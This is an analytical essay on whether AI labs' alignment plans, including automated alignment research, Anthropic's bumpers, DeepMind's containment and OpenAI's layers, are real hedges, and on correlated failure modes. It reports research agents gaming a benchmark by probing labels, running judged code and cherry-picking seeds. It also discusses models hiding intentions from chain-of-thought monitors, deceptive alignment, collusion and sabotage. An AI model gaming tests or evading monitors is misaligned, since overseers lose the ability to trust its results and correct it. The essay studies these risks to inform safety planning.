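Suppose an alignment agenda and the first dangerous model are both five years away without AI's help, and that AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people. If AI can do 80% of capability research, the dangerous model arrives in 1.4 years. If AI can do only 60% of alignment research, the agenda takes 2.3 years and finishes about 11 months after the model arrives. A lab can therefore more than double the speed of its alignment research and still finish too late if capability research speeds up more.

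There is some reason to expect a difference in this direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) observes that alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems than capability research. It is easy to see that a model scores higher on a coding test, but hard to tell whether it has become more honest or just better at seeming honest.

### AI's results in alignment research

Anthropic tested part of the mechanism on the problem that the Superalignment team had studied in December 2023. Leike took part, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the safety researchers who left OpenAI after the team's end. The task is to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, much as people might one day have to train models smarter than themselves. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

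(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model would get 80% with perfect training, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days. This took about 800 hours of agent time and cost around $18,000 in total. The agents developed their methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and the best of these methods also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant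 improvement. The researchers tried only that one method, and they suspect they did not adapt it well enough.

The agents also cheated. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether their score rose. Others ran the code that they were supposed to judge, or trained many versions of a model with different random settings and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers could detect the cheating because they knew the task's right answer. They could not catch an agent exaggerating its evidence for a new theory of deception in the same way, because there would be no known answer to check it against.

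Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect verification to become harder if training rewards agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but that nobody understands. One remedy they suggest is to also train the agents to make their work easy to understand.

A second Anthropic project came closer to the step from A to B. It used automated researchers on the ten measurable alignment failures mentioned earlier, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers. The human researchers had at most eight hours and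 could not test and revise their ideas. Anthropic therefore treats the result as evidence for having AI find promising methods that people then refine, not as a fair contest.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

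This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic also had Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts for cheating by the research agents, and it found attempts in 39 (2.4%). The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

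### How much AI research does AI do now?

OpenAI is now aiming for a general AI researcher, not one devoted to alignment. In October 2025, Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI wants the 2028 system to advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

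OpenAI's original plan has slipped. In 2023, the company aimed to build an automated researcher and use it to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027. It now aims to build just the researcher by March 2028, eight months after the original deadline for both.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the intern goal. Its system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure measures effort rather than useful results, and the agents still rarely did high-level planning. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше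 роботи* reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The best outside measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

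METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If the overall pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

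Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real progress. Even so, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing, which Mowshowitz quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which is two years of progress in one year.

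These figures describe progress in capabilities. An equivalent figure for alignment would be at least as important, but there is no agreed index of alignment progress. Benchmarks for known failures could form part of one, but they would leave out the unsolved conceptual problems, which may determine whether the methods work on superintelligence.

Most of the speed-up at Anthropic still comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. People can therefore still direct and judge the research. They may not have long to prepare for AI that works without them, since METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress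 over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Does automation widen the portfolio?

AI labour could make it practical to pursue many agendas at once. Wen and colleagues argue that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can pursue vaguer and riskier ideas. An agenda with only five people, too few to succeed on their own, might succeed if they had a thousand agents.

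In the earlier example of a divided budget, if AI raised each of the three independent agendas' chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that at least one works would rise from 0.271 to 0.657.

But the three agendas would no longer be independent if the same model did the research for all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that makes all three fail. The chance of at least one success falls to 0.8 × 0.657, or about 0.53, which is still nearly twice the figure without AI. Automation would make success less likely only if the chance of such a flaw exceeded about 59%. A lab can therefore have good reason to automate even though a single flaw could then make all its agendas fail.

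This calculation treats all failures alike, but a fallback helps only if the lab notices that its research has failed. If the flaw always produces convincing but worthless methods, automation adds a 20% chance of a failure that the lab does not notice, and more variety among the agendas would not reduce that chance.

Using many agents may also not produce many different ideas. When Anthropic gave its nine agents no starting directions, they soon settled on a few similar approaches and made much less progress. Giving each a different, deliberately vague direction largely solved the problem. In the later project, 98% of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Automation can widen a portfolio, but so far people have had to supply much of the variety.

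### What remains without automated research

The removal test gives different results for current models and for superintelligence. For current models, automation mainly multiplies what people can do. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost their research agents tomorrow, people could continue every agenda described so far, only more slowly. The labs would also lose some evidence about their present models, because they use AI to run audits and read transcripts, but people could replace part of it by checking smaller samples themselves.

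Without AI doing alignment research, little of the published plans for superintelligence would remain. OpenAI's 2023 programme consisted almost entirely of building an automated researcher and using it. Pachocki also expects theorists to need help from more powerful AI. Bowman wrote that if a lab has adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman models, this will probably be "only because" AI accelerated safety research beforehand. He had high hopes for interpretability but thought complete success unlikely, so he did not expect it to remove the need for automated research.

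Defenders of the approach can reply that labs need to automate alignment research because capability research is moving so fast, not because the problem itself requires automation. In the five-year example, people working without AI would finish the alignment agenda 3.6 years after the dangerous model arrived, but they would finish on time if the lab also stopped using AI to accelerate capability research. A lab could partly slow that research by limiting the use of new models in building their successors. Bowman's list also includes preparing to pause development until adequate safeguards are ready, even if the pause badly hurts the company. On this view, the labs depend on automated alignment research because they have chosen to automate capability research, and they or their governments could choose differently.

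The reply is sound but incomplete. Its fallback is to slow down, which competition makes difficult. Human researchers might also be unable to solve the problem however much time they have, in which case slowing down would prevent the harm but never produce an aligned superintelligence.

The bet has one natural hedge. If AI turns out to be bad at research in general, labs will lose much of the help they expected with alignment, but capability research will not speed up much either, so people will have more time to work on alignment themselves. The bet is dangerous mainly when AI is good enough to build more capable models but not good enough, or not trustworthy enough, to align them.

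The evidence so far makes that combination quite plausible. Agents do best on well-specified tasks with clear scores, which are more common in capability research. They also improve quickly on alignment problems when someone supplies a good measure of success, which is why Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to replace having ideas as the bottleneck. A lab could hedge the bet by keeping enough people on evaluation design and testing whether they can spot flawed alignment research deliberately mixed in with sound results. OpenAI's March 2028 goal does not require such a hedge, because a system could qualify as an AI researcher through capability experiments alone.

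## Are the labs' lists of methods real hedges?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published plans that combine several methods. The lists contain fewer hedges than their length suggests, because many of the methods serve different purposes and cannot replace one another. The labs are best hedged for models about as capable as human experts. For much more capable models, all three expect to need AI's help with alignment.

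### Alternatives and steps

Methods are alternatives if any one of them is enough, and steps if the plan needs all of them. A traveller who can get to the airport by train, bus or taxi has three alternatives. Getting to the airport and having a valid passport are steps, because the traveller needs both, and a good bus service doesn't make up for an expired passport.

Suppose three independent methods each have a 0.8 chance of working. If they are alternatives, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992. If they are steps that must all work, the chance of success is 0.8³ = 0.512. A longer list of methods can therefore make a plan more or less likely to succeed, depending on whether the added methods are alternatives or steps.

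Most plans include both methods that must all work and methods that can replace each other. If the methods are compatible, a backup for each step raises the chance of success more than a backup for the whole plan. Suppose a lab needs one method to train a safe model and another to check it, each with an independent 0.8 chance of working, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.64. A complete second plan of the same kind would raise the chance that at least one plan works to 0.870. But if either training method can be used with either check, the chance rises to (1 − 0.2²)² = 0.922, because the lab can pair whichever training method works with whichever check works.

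### Anthropic's 2023 portfolio

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic listed six research directions.

| Research direction | What researchers do | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Use AI to help people supervise AI | Make models safer |
| Process-oriented learning | Reward a model for following steps that experts approve, whatever the result | Make models safer |
| Interpretability | Reverse-engineer a model's computations | Check models |
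| Understanding generalization | Trace a model's outputs back to its training data | Check models |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Train traits such as deception into small models and study them | Anticipate failures |
| Societal impacts | Measure bias and other effects on society | Inform policy and use |

Scalable oversight and process-oriented learning are partial alternatives. Anthropic thought process-oriented learning might be the best way to train safe models up to and somewhat beyond human ability. If research on scalable oversight failed, the company could still use process-oriented learning for part of that range. But experts have to understand the steps they approve, so process-oriented learning is a poor substitute for scalable oversight when models are far more capable than they are.

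Removing interpretability would damage the plan more. If the two training methods worked, Anthropic expected to have models that looked aligned even on very hard tests. It would then be in either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. Telling these apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". Success in the other directions therefore makes the plan depend more on interpretability, because a model that behaves well in every test could fit either scenario.

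A researcher at Anthropic, answering questions about the document on a forum, said that interpretability was meant to fill gaps in the portfolio for pessimistic scenarios and might well not succeed in time. The researcher also described some partial hedges. Models may try to deceive people before they can do it well, so testers might catch the attempt in a small or half-trained model. Researchers could also relax a model's supervision to see whether it misbehaves while it is still too weak to do harm. Both hedges depend on deception being clumsy at first and on researchers testing for it at that stage.

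The same researcher would not give official probabilities for the three scenarios, but said that views within Anthropic averaged out to roughly equal weight on each. Even so, the company was in some ways investing more in the optimistic end, where it saw easy gains, such as raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. That is a sensible way to allocate additional resources, because if two scenarios are equally likely, a gain of 10 percentage points in one is worth more than a gain of 2 in the other. But it leaves the least investment for the scenario in which alignment is hardest.

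A critic in the same discussion objected that work suited to one scenario can do harm in another. Anthropic builds frontier models partly because it believes that safety research needs them. Building them is fairly harmless if alignment is easy but dangerous if it is nearly impossible. A hedge should help when the main bet fails, but this part of the plan would make that situation worse. Anthropic had acknowledged the trade-off, but it feared that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

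### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (Sam Bowman, 2025) proposes catching and fixing misalignment without first solving alignment in theory. The lab trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel. When it sees a warning sign, it looks for the approximate cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, and tries again. It finishes when the warning signs stop, or changes plans if it keeps failing in the same way. After release, the lab monitors the model and may retrain it if problems appear.

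Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that they cheated on coding tasks, and reduced the cheating by adjusting its usual training.

Bowman would not rely on any single check, but he expects about half a dozen good ones to catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. A model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its readable internal features, and tell real opportunities for harm from staged ones, to escape them all.

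The checks in Anthropic's bumpers plan are true alternatives. Suppose there are six, each independently catching 60% of misaligned models. Together they would miss about 0.4%. Without interpretability, the other five would miss about 1%, which is worse but not disastrous. The plan therefore passes the removal test for any one check, if the checks are largely independent.

The bumpers do not hedge against a general failure of detection, because every bumper is a way of noticing misalignment. Bowman's key premise is that some known technique could expose a dangerously misaligned early model before it does irreversible harm. In support, he wrote that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This record is reassuring about the faults people have seen, but a fault that evaded every test would not appear in it until it caused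 harm.

Retraining also has no alternative. If the checks catch 99% of misaligned models but retraining fixes only 80% of those, the lab ends up with an aligned model in 79% of the cases where it started with a misaligned one. The lab knows about most of the remaining failures, so it can still decide not to release those models.

Like Amodei, Bowman worries that repeated retraining selects for models that evade the checks. How serious this is depends partly on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the checks together miss 1% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, the figure is 16%, and the lab needs about 17 attempts on average to produce a model that passes. A lab that gets a passing model only after many failures should therefore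 trust that model less, even if the checks haven't weakened. Bowman thinks that a lab with excellent versions of all the bumpers could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening them much, but that one with two or three might be in trouble after a handful.

Bowman expects the plan's premises to start failing once models reason much better than people, since they may find ways around the checks that no human tester thought of. He hopes human-level AI will be doing much of the safety research by then. The bumpers are a well-diversified way to align the first automated researchers, but aligning more capable models depends on those researchers' work.

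### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Google DeepMind made five assumptions:

- Developers will keep using today's basic methods.
- AI can surpass human ability.
- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.
- AI might greatly accelerate its own development.
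- Capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them.

Three of these assumptions are precautions, because DeepMind's task becomes easier if AI stalls at human level, arrives late or never accelerates its own development. Only the assumptions that today's methods will continue and that progress won't jump suddenly could make the plan fail if they are wrong. DeepMind says it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach if a different kind of AI replaced today's. It recommends investing in slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, but leaves this out of its main plan because it wants protections it could put in place at any time.

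DeepMind's defences against misalignment are training and containment. Its training relies on scalable oversight, which it calls amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge a model's output. For example, a lawyer could not easily check an AI-written contract of several thousand pages, but could judge a flaw that a second AI pointed out in a few lines. DeepMind would then look for situations where the model still behaves badly and train it on those.

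Containment is meant to limit the damage if training fails. DeepMind would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, restricting its access and recording its actions. A monitor that uses little compute would read everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable one that uses more.

DeepMind's plan does not depend on interpretability, which DeepMind says could strengthen its other defences but was still too immature for the most important uses. On this point DeepMind is better hedged than Anthropic. Training and containment are also partly alternatives, because containment is supposed to prevent severe harm if training fails to align a model.

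Amplified oversight is the closest thing to a central bet in DeepMind's plan, because both defences, training and containment, would be weaker without it. Training would lose its source of reliable feedback on superhuman work. Containment would lose its best monitor, since DeepMind also wants to use amplified oversight to monitor the hardest cases. Access limits would remain, along with monitors that can recognise obvious misbehaviour.

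DeepMind lists four ways to argue that a model is not dangerously misaligned, any one of which could be enough: the model is incapable of severe harm, supervisors would catch it, its training gave it the right goals, or researchers understand it well enough to certify it. But DeepMind expected that the incapacity argument might soon stop applying. It saw no clear way to show that training had covered enough situations, and said researchers were far from understanding a model well enough to certify it. For a capable model, supervision was therefore already close to being the only usable argument.

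### Does Google's plan need eight things to go right?

In June 2026, Michael Dickens argued in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that Google DeepMind's plan is the best he knows of from any frontier company, but that it fails if any of eight conditions is false. He had drafted the essay soon after the plan came out and warned that he was unsure whether the labs' plans had since changed. The table lists his conditions and what could happen if each failed.

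| Condition | Is it strictly necessary? | Could the lab notice and repair a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve without unexpectedly large jumps | Mostly, though the plan can tolerate rare, narrow jumps | It would probably notice, but perhaps too late |
| There is enough time to develop protections | Yes | Yes, by delaying the model |
| Somebody can determine which capability level is dangerous | No, a cautious guess would do | Yes, by lowering the threshold |
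| Tests reveal dangerous capabilities | Yes, unless the lab assumes the worst | Not reliably, if the model hides them |
| The AI that does alignment research is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it does not need to be aligned | Yes, if AI leads the research | Not reliably |
| Google spends enough computing power on alignment | Yes, if AI leads the research | Yes, by changing the budget |
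| AI able to solve alignment is not an existential threat | No, if containment works | Perhaps, by tightening containment |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Yes, if AI leads the research | Only by not building superintelligence |

Dickens gives no probabilities. If each condition had an independent 0.9 chance of holding, all eight would hold with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even if every part is likely to work. Each condition would need a probability of about 0.917 for the plan to have an even chance of succeeding.

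The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each condition, rising to 0.66 at 0.95 and falling to 0.17 at 0.8. It also depends on how finely the plan is divided. Splitting each condition in two and giving all sixteen parts a 0.9 chance yields 0.19 for the same plan. The figure of 0.43 illustrates how the probabilities multiply and is not an estimate of DeepMind's prospects.

The conditions are also not independent. Smooth progress makes it easier to prepare protections in time and to recognise dangerous capability levels. If the first four conditions in the table always held or failed together, and the rest were independent, the chance that all eight hold would be 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If each condition has a 0.9 chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold can be anywhere from 0.2, if no two ever fail together, to 0.9, if all eight always fail together.

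The last four conditions apply only if AI does the alignment research. Dickens overstates his case when he writes that the plan requires this, because DeepMind calls automation a way to speed up alignment research, not its primary aim. DeepMind also leaves risks specific to superintelligence to future work. For the human-level systems it mainly addresses, only the first four conditions matter, and the probability that all four hold would be 0.66.

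Dickens is closer to the truth about what comes next. DeepMind expects automated researchers to replace human ones before anyone builds superintelligence, and says a key part of safety will then be having each aligned AI help align the next. It also says that if AI greatly accelerates AI development, safety work will have to accelerate as much. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests this could matter before superintelligence arrives.

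The condition about the research AI's alignment is easier to satisfy because any one of three alternatives would meet it. If each had an independent 0.54 chance of holding, at least one would hold with probability 0.90. But DeepMind gives a reason to doubt the third alternative, that the AI need not be aligned. Containment can stop a model from causing a catastrophe without making it do its best work, and sabotage of original research is hard to detect. DeepMind therefore says that alignment research can be handed over only by training an aligned model. Without the third alternative, the probability falls to 0.79.

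Noticing failures matters as much as avoiding them. A lab could plausibly repair five of the failures in the table: sudden jumps, lack of time, a wrong threshold, too little computing power, and AI that is dangerous but containable. If the lab had a 50% chance of repairing each one in time, each of those five conditions would effectively have a 0.95 chance of being met. With the other three still at 0.9, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.43 to 0.56. Most of the remaining risk would come from tests that miss a capability, a research AI that hides its misalignment, and a problem too hard for that AI to solve.

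Dickens recommends plans in which one action can work even if the condition another depends on is false, and he would apply the same principle within each action. Backups that depend on different conditions are less likely to all fail together. He credits DeepMind with including such a backup once, by pairing training with containment, and wants companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. One commenter on the essay suggested adding easy measures that don't interfere with anything else, such as putting more stories about well-behaved AI into training data. Such a measure would probably do little, but it would rarely make another method less likely to work.

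### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out five principles: learning from real-world use, layering defences, preferring methods that improve as models do, keeping humans in control, and sharing the work with others. These are mostly guides for choosing methods, so it is harder to remove one and see how the safety argument changes.

OpenAI's layered defenses are the part of its plan that most resembles a hedge. OpenAI trains models to follow safety values, handle conflicting instructions, cope with uncertainty and resist manipulation, and it adds monitoring, information security and the use of public sources to spot threats. This is defense in depth, so the layers are alternatives in form, but they do not all address the same danger. Training a model to resist manipulation helps against malicious users but not against a model with bad aims of its own.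 The layers relevant to hidden misalignment are the training in values, the monitoring, and any security measures that limit the model's actions.

OpenAI also depends on gradual progress. It once expected human-level AI to arrive suddenly, but now sees it as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and so believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It accepts that lessons from earlier models may not fully apply to later ones. If a new model differed sharply from its predecessors, those lessons would be much less useful just when the company needed them.

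For superintelligence, OpenAI's published case is much narrower. The company believes it can use greater intelligence to align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven". It describes no separate approach to use if this is wrong. Pachocki later said that chain-of-thought monitoring is OpenAI's primary bet for checking alignment, which makes the plan clearer and shows that the layers are not equally important.

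One layer can also damage another. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to hide its intentions from the monitor. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some released models. The company fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of training, but because it can happen by accident, the company has to keep checking whether the layers are still separate.

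### Meta, xAI and the Safety Index

Meta and xAI have published rules for managing risk, but no comparable plan for aligning very capable AI. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, updated in April 2026, added loss of control as a category of risk, with two scenarios in which important control mechanisms fail. Meta also promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, on matters such as honesty and accepting shutdown, and to report how well the model follows it. These checks are useful, but they do not explain how Meta would get a model to behave that way once people could no longer judge its work.

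xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, sets numerical thresholds for a few serious risks and mentions shutting down a system until the company has a more targeted response. The Index found no later progress on a long-term strategy and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The removal test has little to remove at either company.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies, though not every expert graded every subject. For "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds people, Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind received D, and Meta, xAI and the four other companies failed. The institute's Index found "no explicit strategy" at any of the top three for keeping human-level AI aligned or under control. It also found that no company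 had published a numerical limit on the chance that alignment or control will fail.

The Index finds "no explicit strategy" because its standard is a detailed agenda that is "highly likely" to solve the core problems very soon, and no lab has one. DeepMind's long technical plan and Anthropic's bumpers, which the same pages summarise, do not meet that standard. The grades also cover internal monitoring, published research and support for outside researchers, so DeepMind's lower grade does not mean that its plan is less diversified than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

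The institute is also not neutral about AI development. When it released the results, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts graded independently, but their evidence ended on 3 June 2026 and came mostly from what the companies chose to disclose, so a lab could have received a poor grade because it kept a good plan private.

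One of the experts argued that interpretability is inadequate as a primary strategy because "detection is not prevention", and because finding most problems still leaves some. This is a fair criticism of a plan that stops at detection, but less fair to the bumpers, where a warning leads to retraining or a change of plan. Even there, detection prevents harm only if the lab acts on what it finds, and the experts said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Several of the fixes that Google's plan would need under Dickens' conditions also consist of waiting.

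### What the lists leave out

The published plans seldom reveal how many people or how much computing power each agenda gets. A lab with 100 alignment researchers could put 75 on one agenda and 5 on each of five others, and still truthfully list six agendas. A standard measure of concentration shows the difference. If s_i is the share of researchers working on agenda i, the effective number of agendas is

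N = 1 / Σ s_i²

where Σ means adding up the squared shares. Six equal teams give N = 6. The lab with 75 people on one agenda has N = 1.7, so its research is about as concentrated as if it had fewer than two equal agendas. The lab in the earlier example that divided its researchers 30, 30, 20 and 20 has N = 3.8.

The available figures are too coarse for this calculation. The estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at five labs is not broken down by research agenda. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was a poor guide to what the team received. The Future of Life Institute records that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has more than ten technical staff in its safety centre, which works on the immediate safety of its products.

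Lists of team names are more common. Anthropic has teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous capabilities, among others. OpenAI divides its technical safety work between Safety Systems and Alignment, whose eight subteams and projects include two kinds of interpretability, automated alignment, oversight and control, and several kinds of evaluation. Judging by the names, at least four of the eight mainly examine models. These four may back one another up well, but they cannot replace a training method that fails.

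Labs have honest reasons for not publishing a simple breakdown of staff and computing power by agenda. OpenAI's *Hello World*, the opening post on its alignment research blog, says that many teams share the work of alignment and safety research. A person who builds a monitoring tool may serve three agendas. Headcount can also mislead, since a theorist needs little computing power and an experiment on a frontier model may need a great deal. A lab could address most of these problems by publishing rough ranges for staff and computing power, and by naming the agendas that would have too few people to take over if the largest one failed.

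## Do the different methods fail for the same reasons?

The different methods fail largely for the same reasons. The training methods that labs find easiest to use share most of their weaknesses, and several ways of checking a finished model become less reliable as models become more capable. A lab with five methods may therefore have much less protection than it would from five methods that failed independently.

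### How one cause can defeat several safeguards

Safety engineers often explain defense in depth with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Extra slices help a lot if their holes are in different places, but not at all if every slice has the same hole.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare relying on one safety method that fails with probability 0.01 to relying on ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all fail together, the chance is 0.1, and the lab would be safer with the single method.

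Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose a lab has five methods that each fail with probability 0.1, and that a shared cause, which occurs with probability 0.02, defeats all five. If c is the probability of the shared cause, and q is the chance that a method fails for its own reasons when that cause is absent, then

P(all n methods fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Each method's total failure rate is 0.1, so q is about 0.082 and the second term is less than four in a million. The probability that all five methods fail together is therefore about 0.02, or 2,000 times the 0.00001 expected if they failed independently. The shared cause accounts for only a fifth of each method's failures, so a lab that studied the methods one at a time could easily dismiss it as a minor problem.

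Testing the methods together helps reveal shared causes of failure, but it can still miss rare ones. If a cause occurs in 2% of scenarios, a lab that tests all five methods in 100 independent scenarios has a 13% chance of never encountering it. Tests on current models also can't reveal a cause that appears only in more capable ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of Anthropic's bumpers, in which six independent checks together missed about 0.4% of misaligned models. If 5% of misaligned models can get past all six checks, the checks together miss about 5.2%, or 13 times as many, even though each check still catches 60% overall.

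### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure by asking whether each of seven conditions would threaten each of seven alignment techniques. Three train a model on judgments of its output, which come from people, from another AI model applying written principles, or from a weaker supervisor (the weak-to-strong method). Two more, debate and iterated amplification, are forms of scalable oversight. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Iterated amplification splits a task into parts for weak models and trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation engineering adjusts the directions inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would replace AI agents with a system that only explains observations and answers questions, reporting how uncertain it is.

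| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | The method costs so much money or performance that developers won't use it | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| Extreme or sudden capability growth | Models outgrow the method, or improve too much from one generation to the next | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
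| Early deceptive alignment | A model starts pretending to share its developers' goals early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Collusion | AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
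| Evaluation is no easier than the task | Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Dangerous generalization | Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The table follows Dung and Mai's summary, but their discussion is less favourable to two techniques. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI.

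Human feedback is a natural baseline because it is already a standard part of training. Five of the seven conditions could make it fail. The same five, plus collusion, could make AI feedback and the weak-to-strong method fail, so adding those two methods covers none of the baseline's weaknesses. Debate shares four of the five weaknesses, representation engineering two, iterated amplification one or two, and Scientist AI at most one.

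Scientist AI and iterated amplification would therefore add the most independence, but they are also the methods developers are least likely to adopt. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, and a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, might be better placed to build such systems.

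Among the cheaper options, Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering should withstand most of the conditions that defeat debate. In the table, only dangerous generalization clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate, and it is an open question whether debate works in practice.

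The analysis counts shared failure modes, which is a rough guide to joint failure because a condition that threatens two methods may not defeat both. Suppose a condition has a 0.1 chance of occurring and, if it occurs, each of two methods independently has a 0.5 chance of failing. Each method then fails with probability 0.05, and both fail with probability 0.025. That is ten times the 0.0025 that full independence would give, but still half the failure rate of either method alone. Estimating joint failure therefore requires knowing how likely each condition is and how badly it damages each method, and the analysis provides neither.

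Some of the ratings are also debatable. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to work on models of any capability, since it finds whatever internal mechanism drives a behaviour, but Nanda worries that capable models might learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read. The safety tax also differs in kind from the rest, because it determines whether a lab will use a method, not whether the method works. A lab that has already paid for an expensive technique no longer has that problem.

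Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It is theoretical and covers only ways of training and designing models. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety evaluations and control, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently. The omitted methods include many of the labs' hedges, such as Google DeepMind's containment and most of Anthropic's bumpers.

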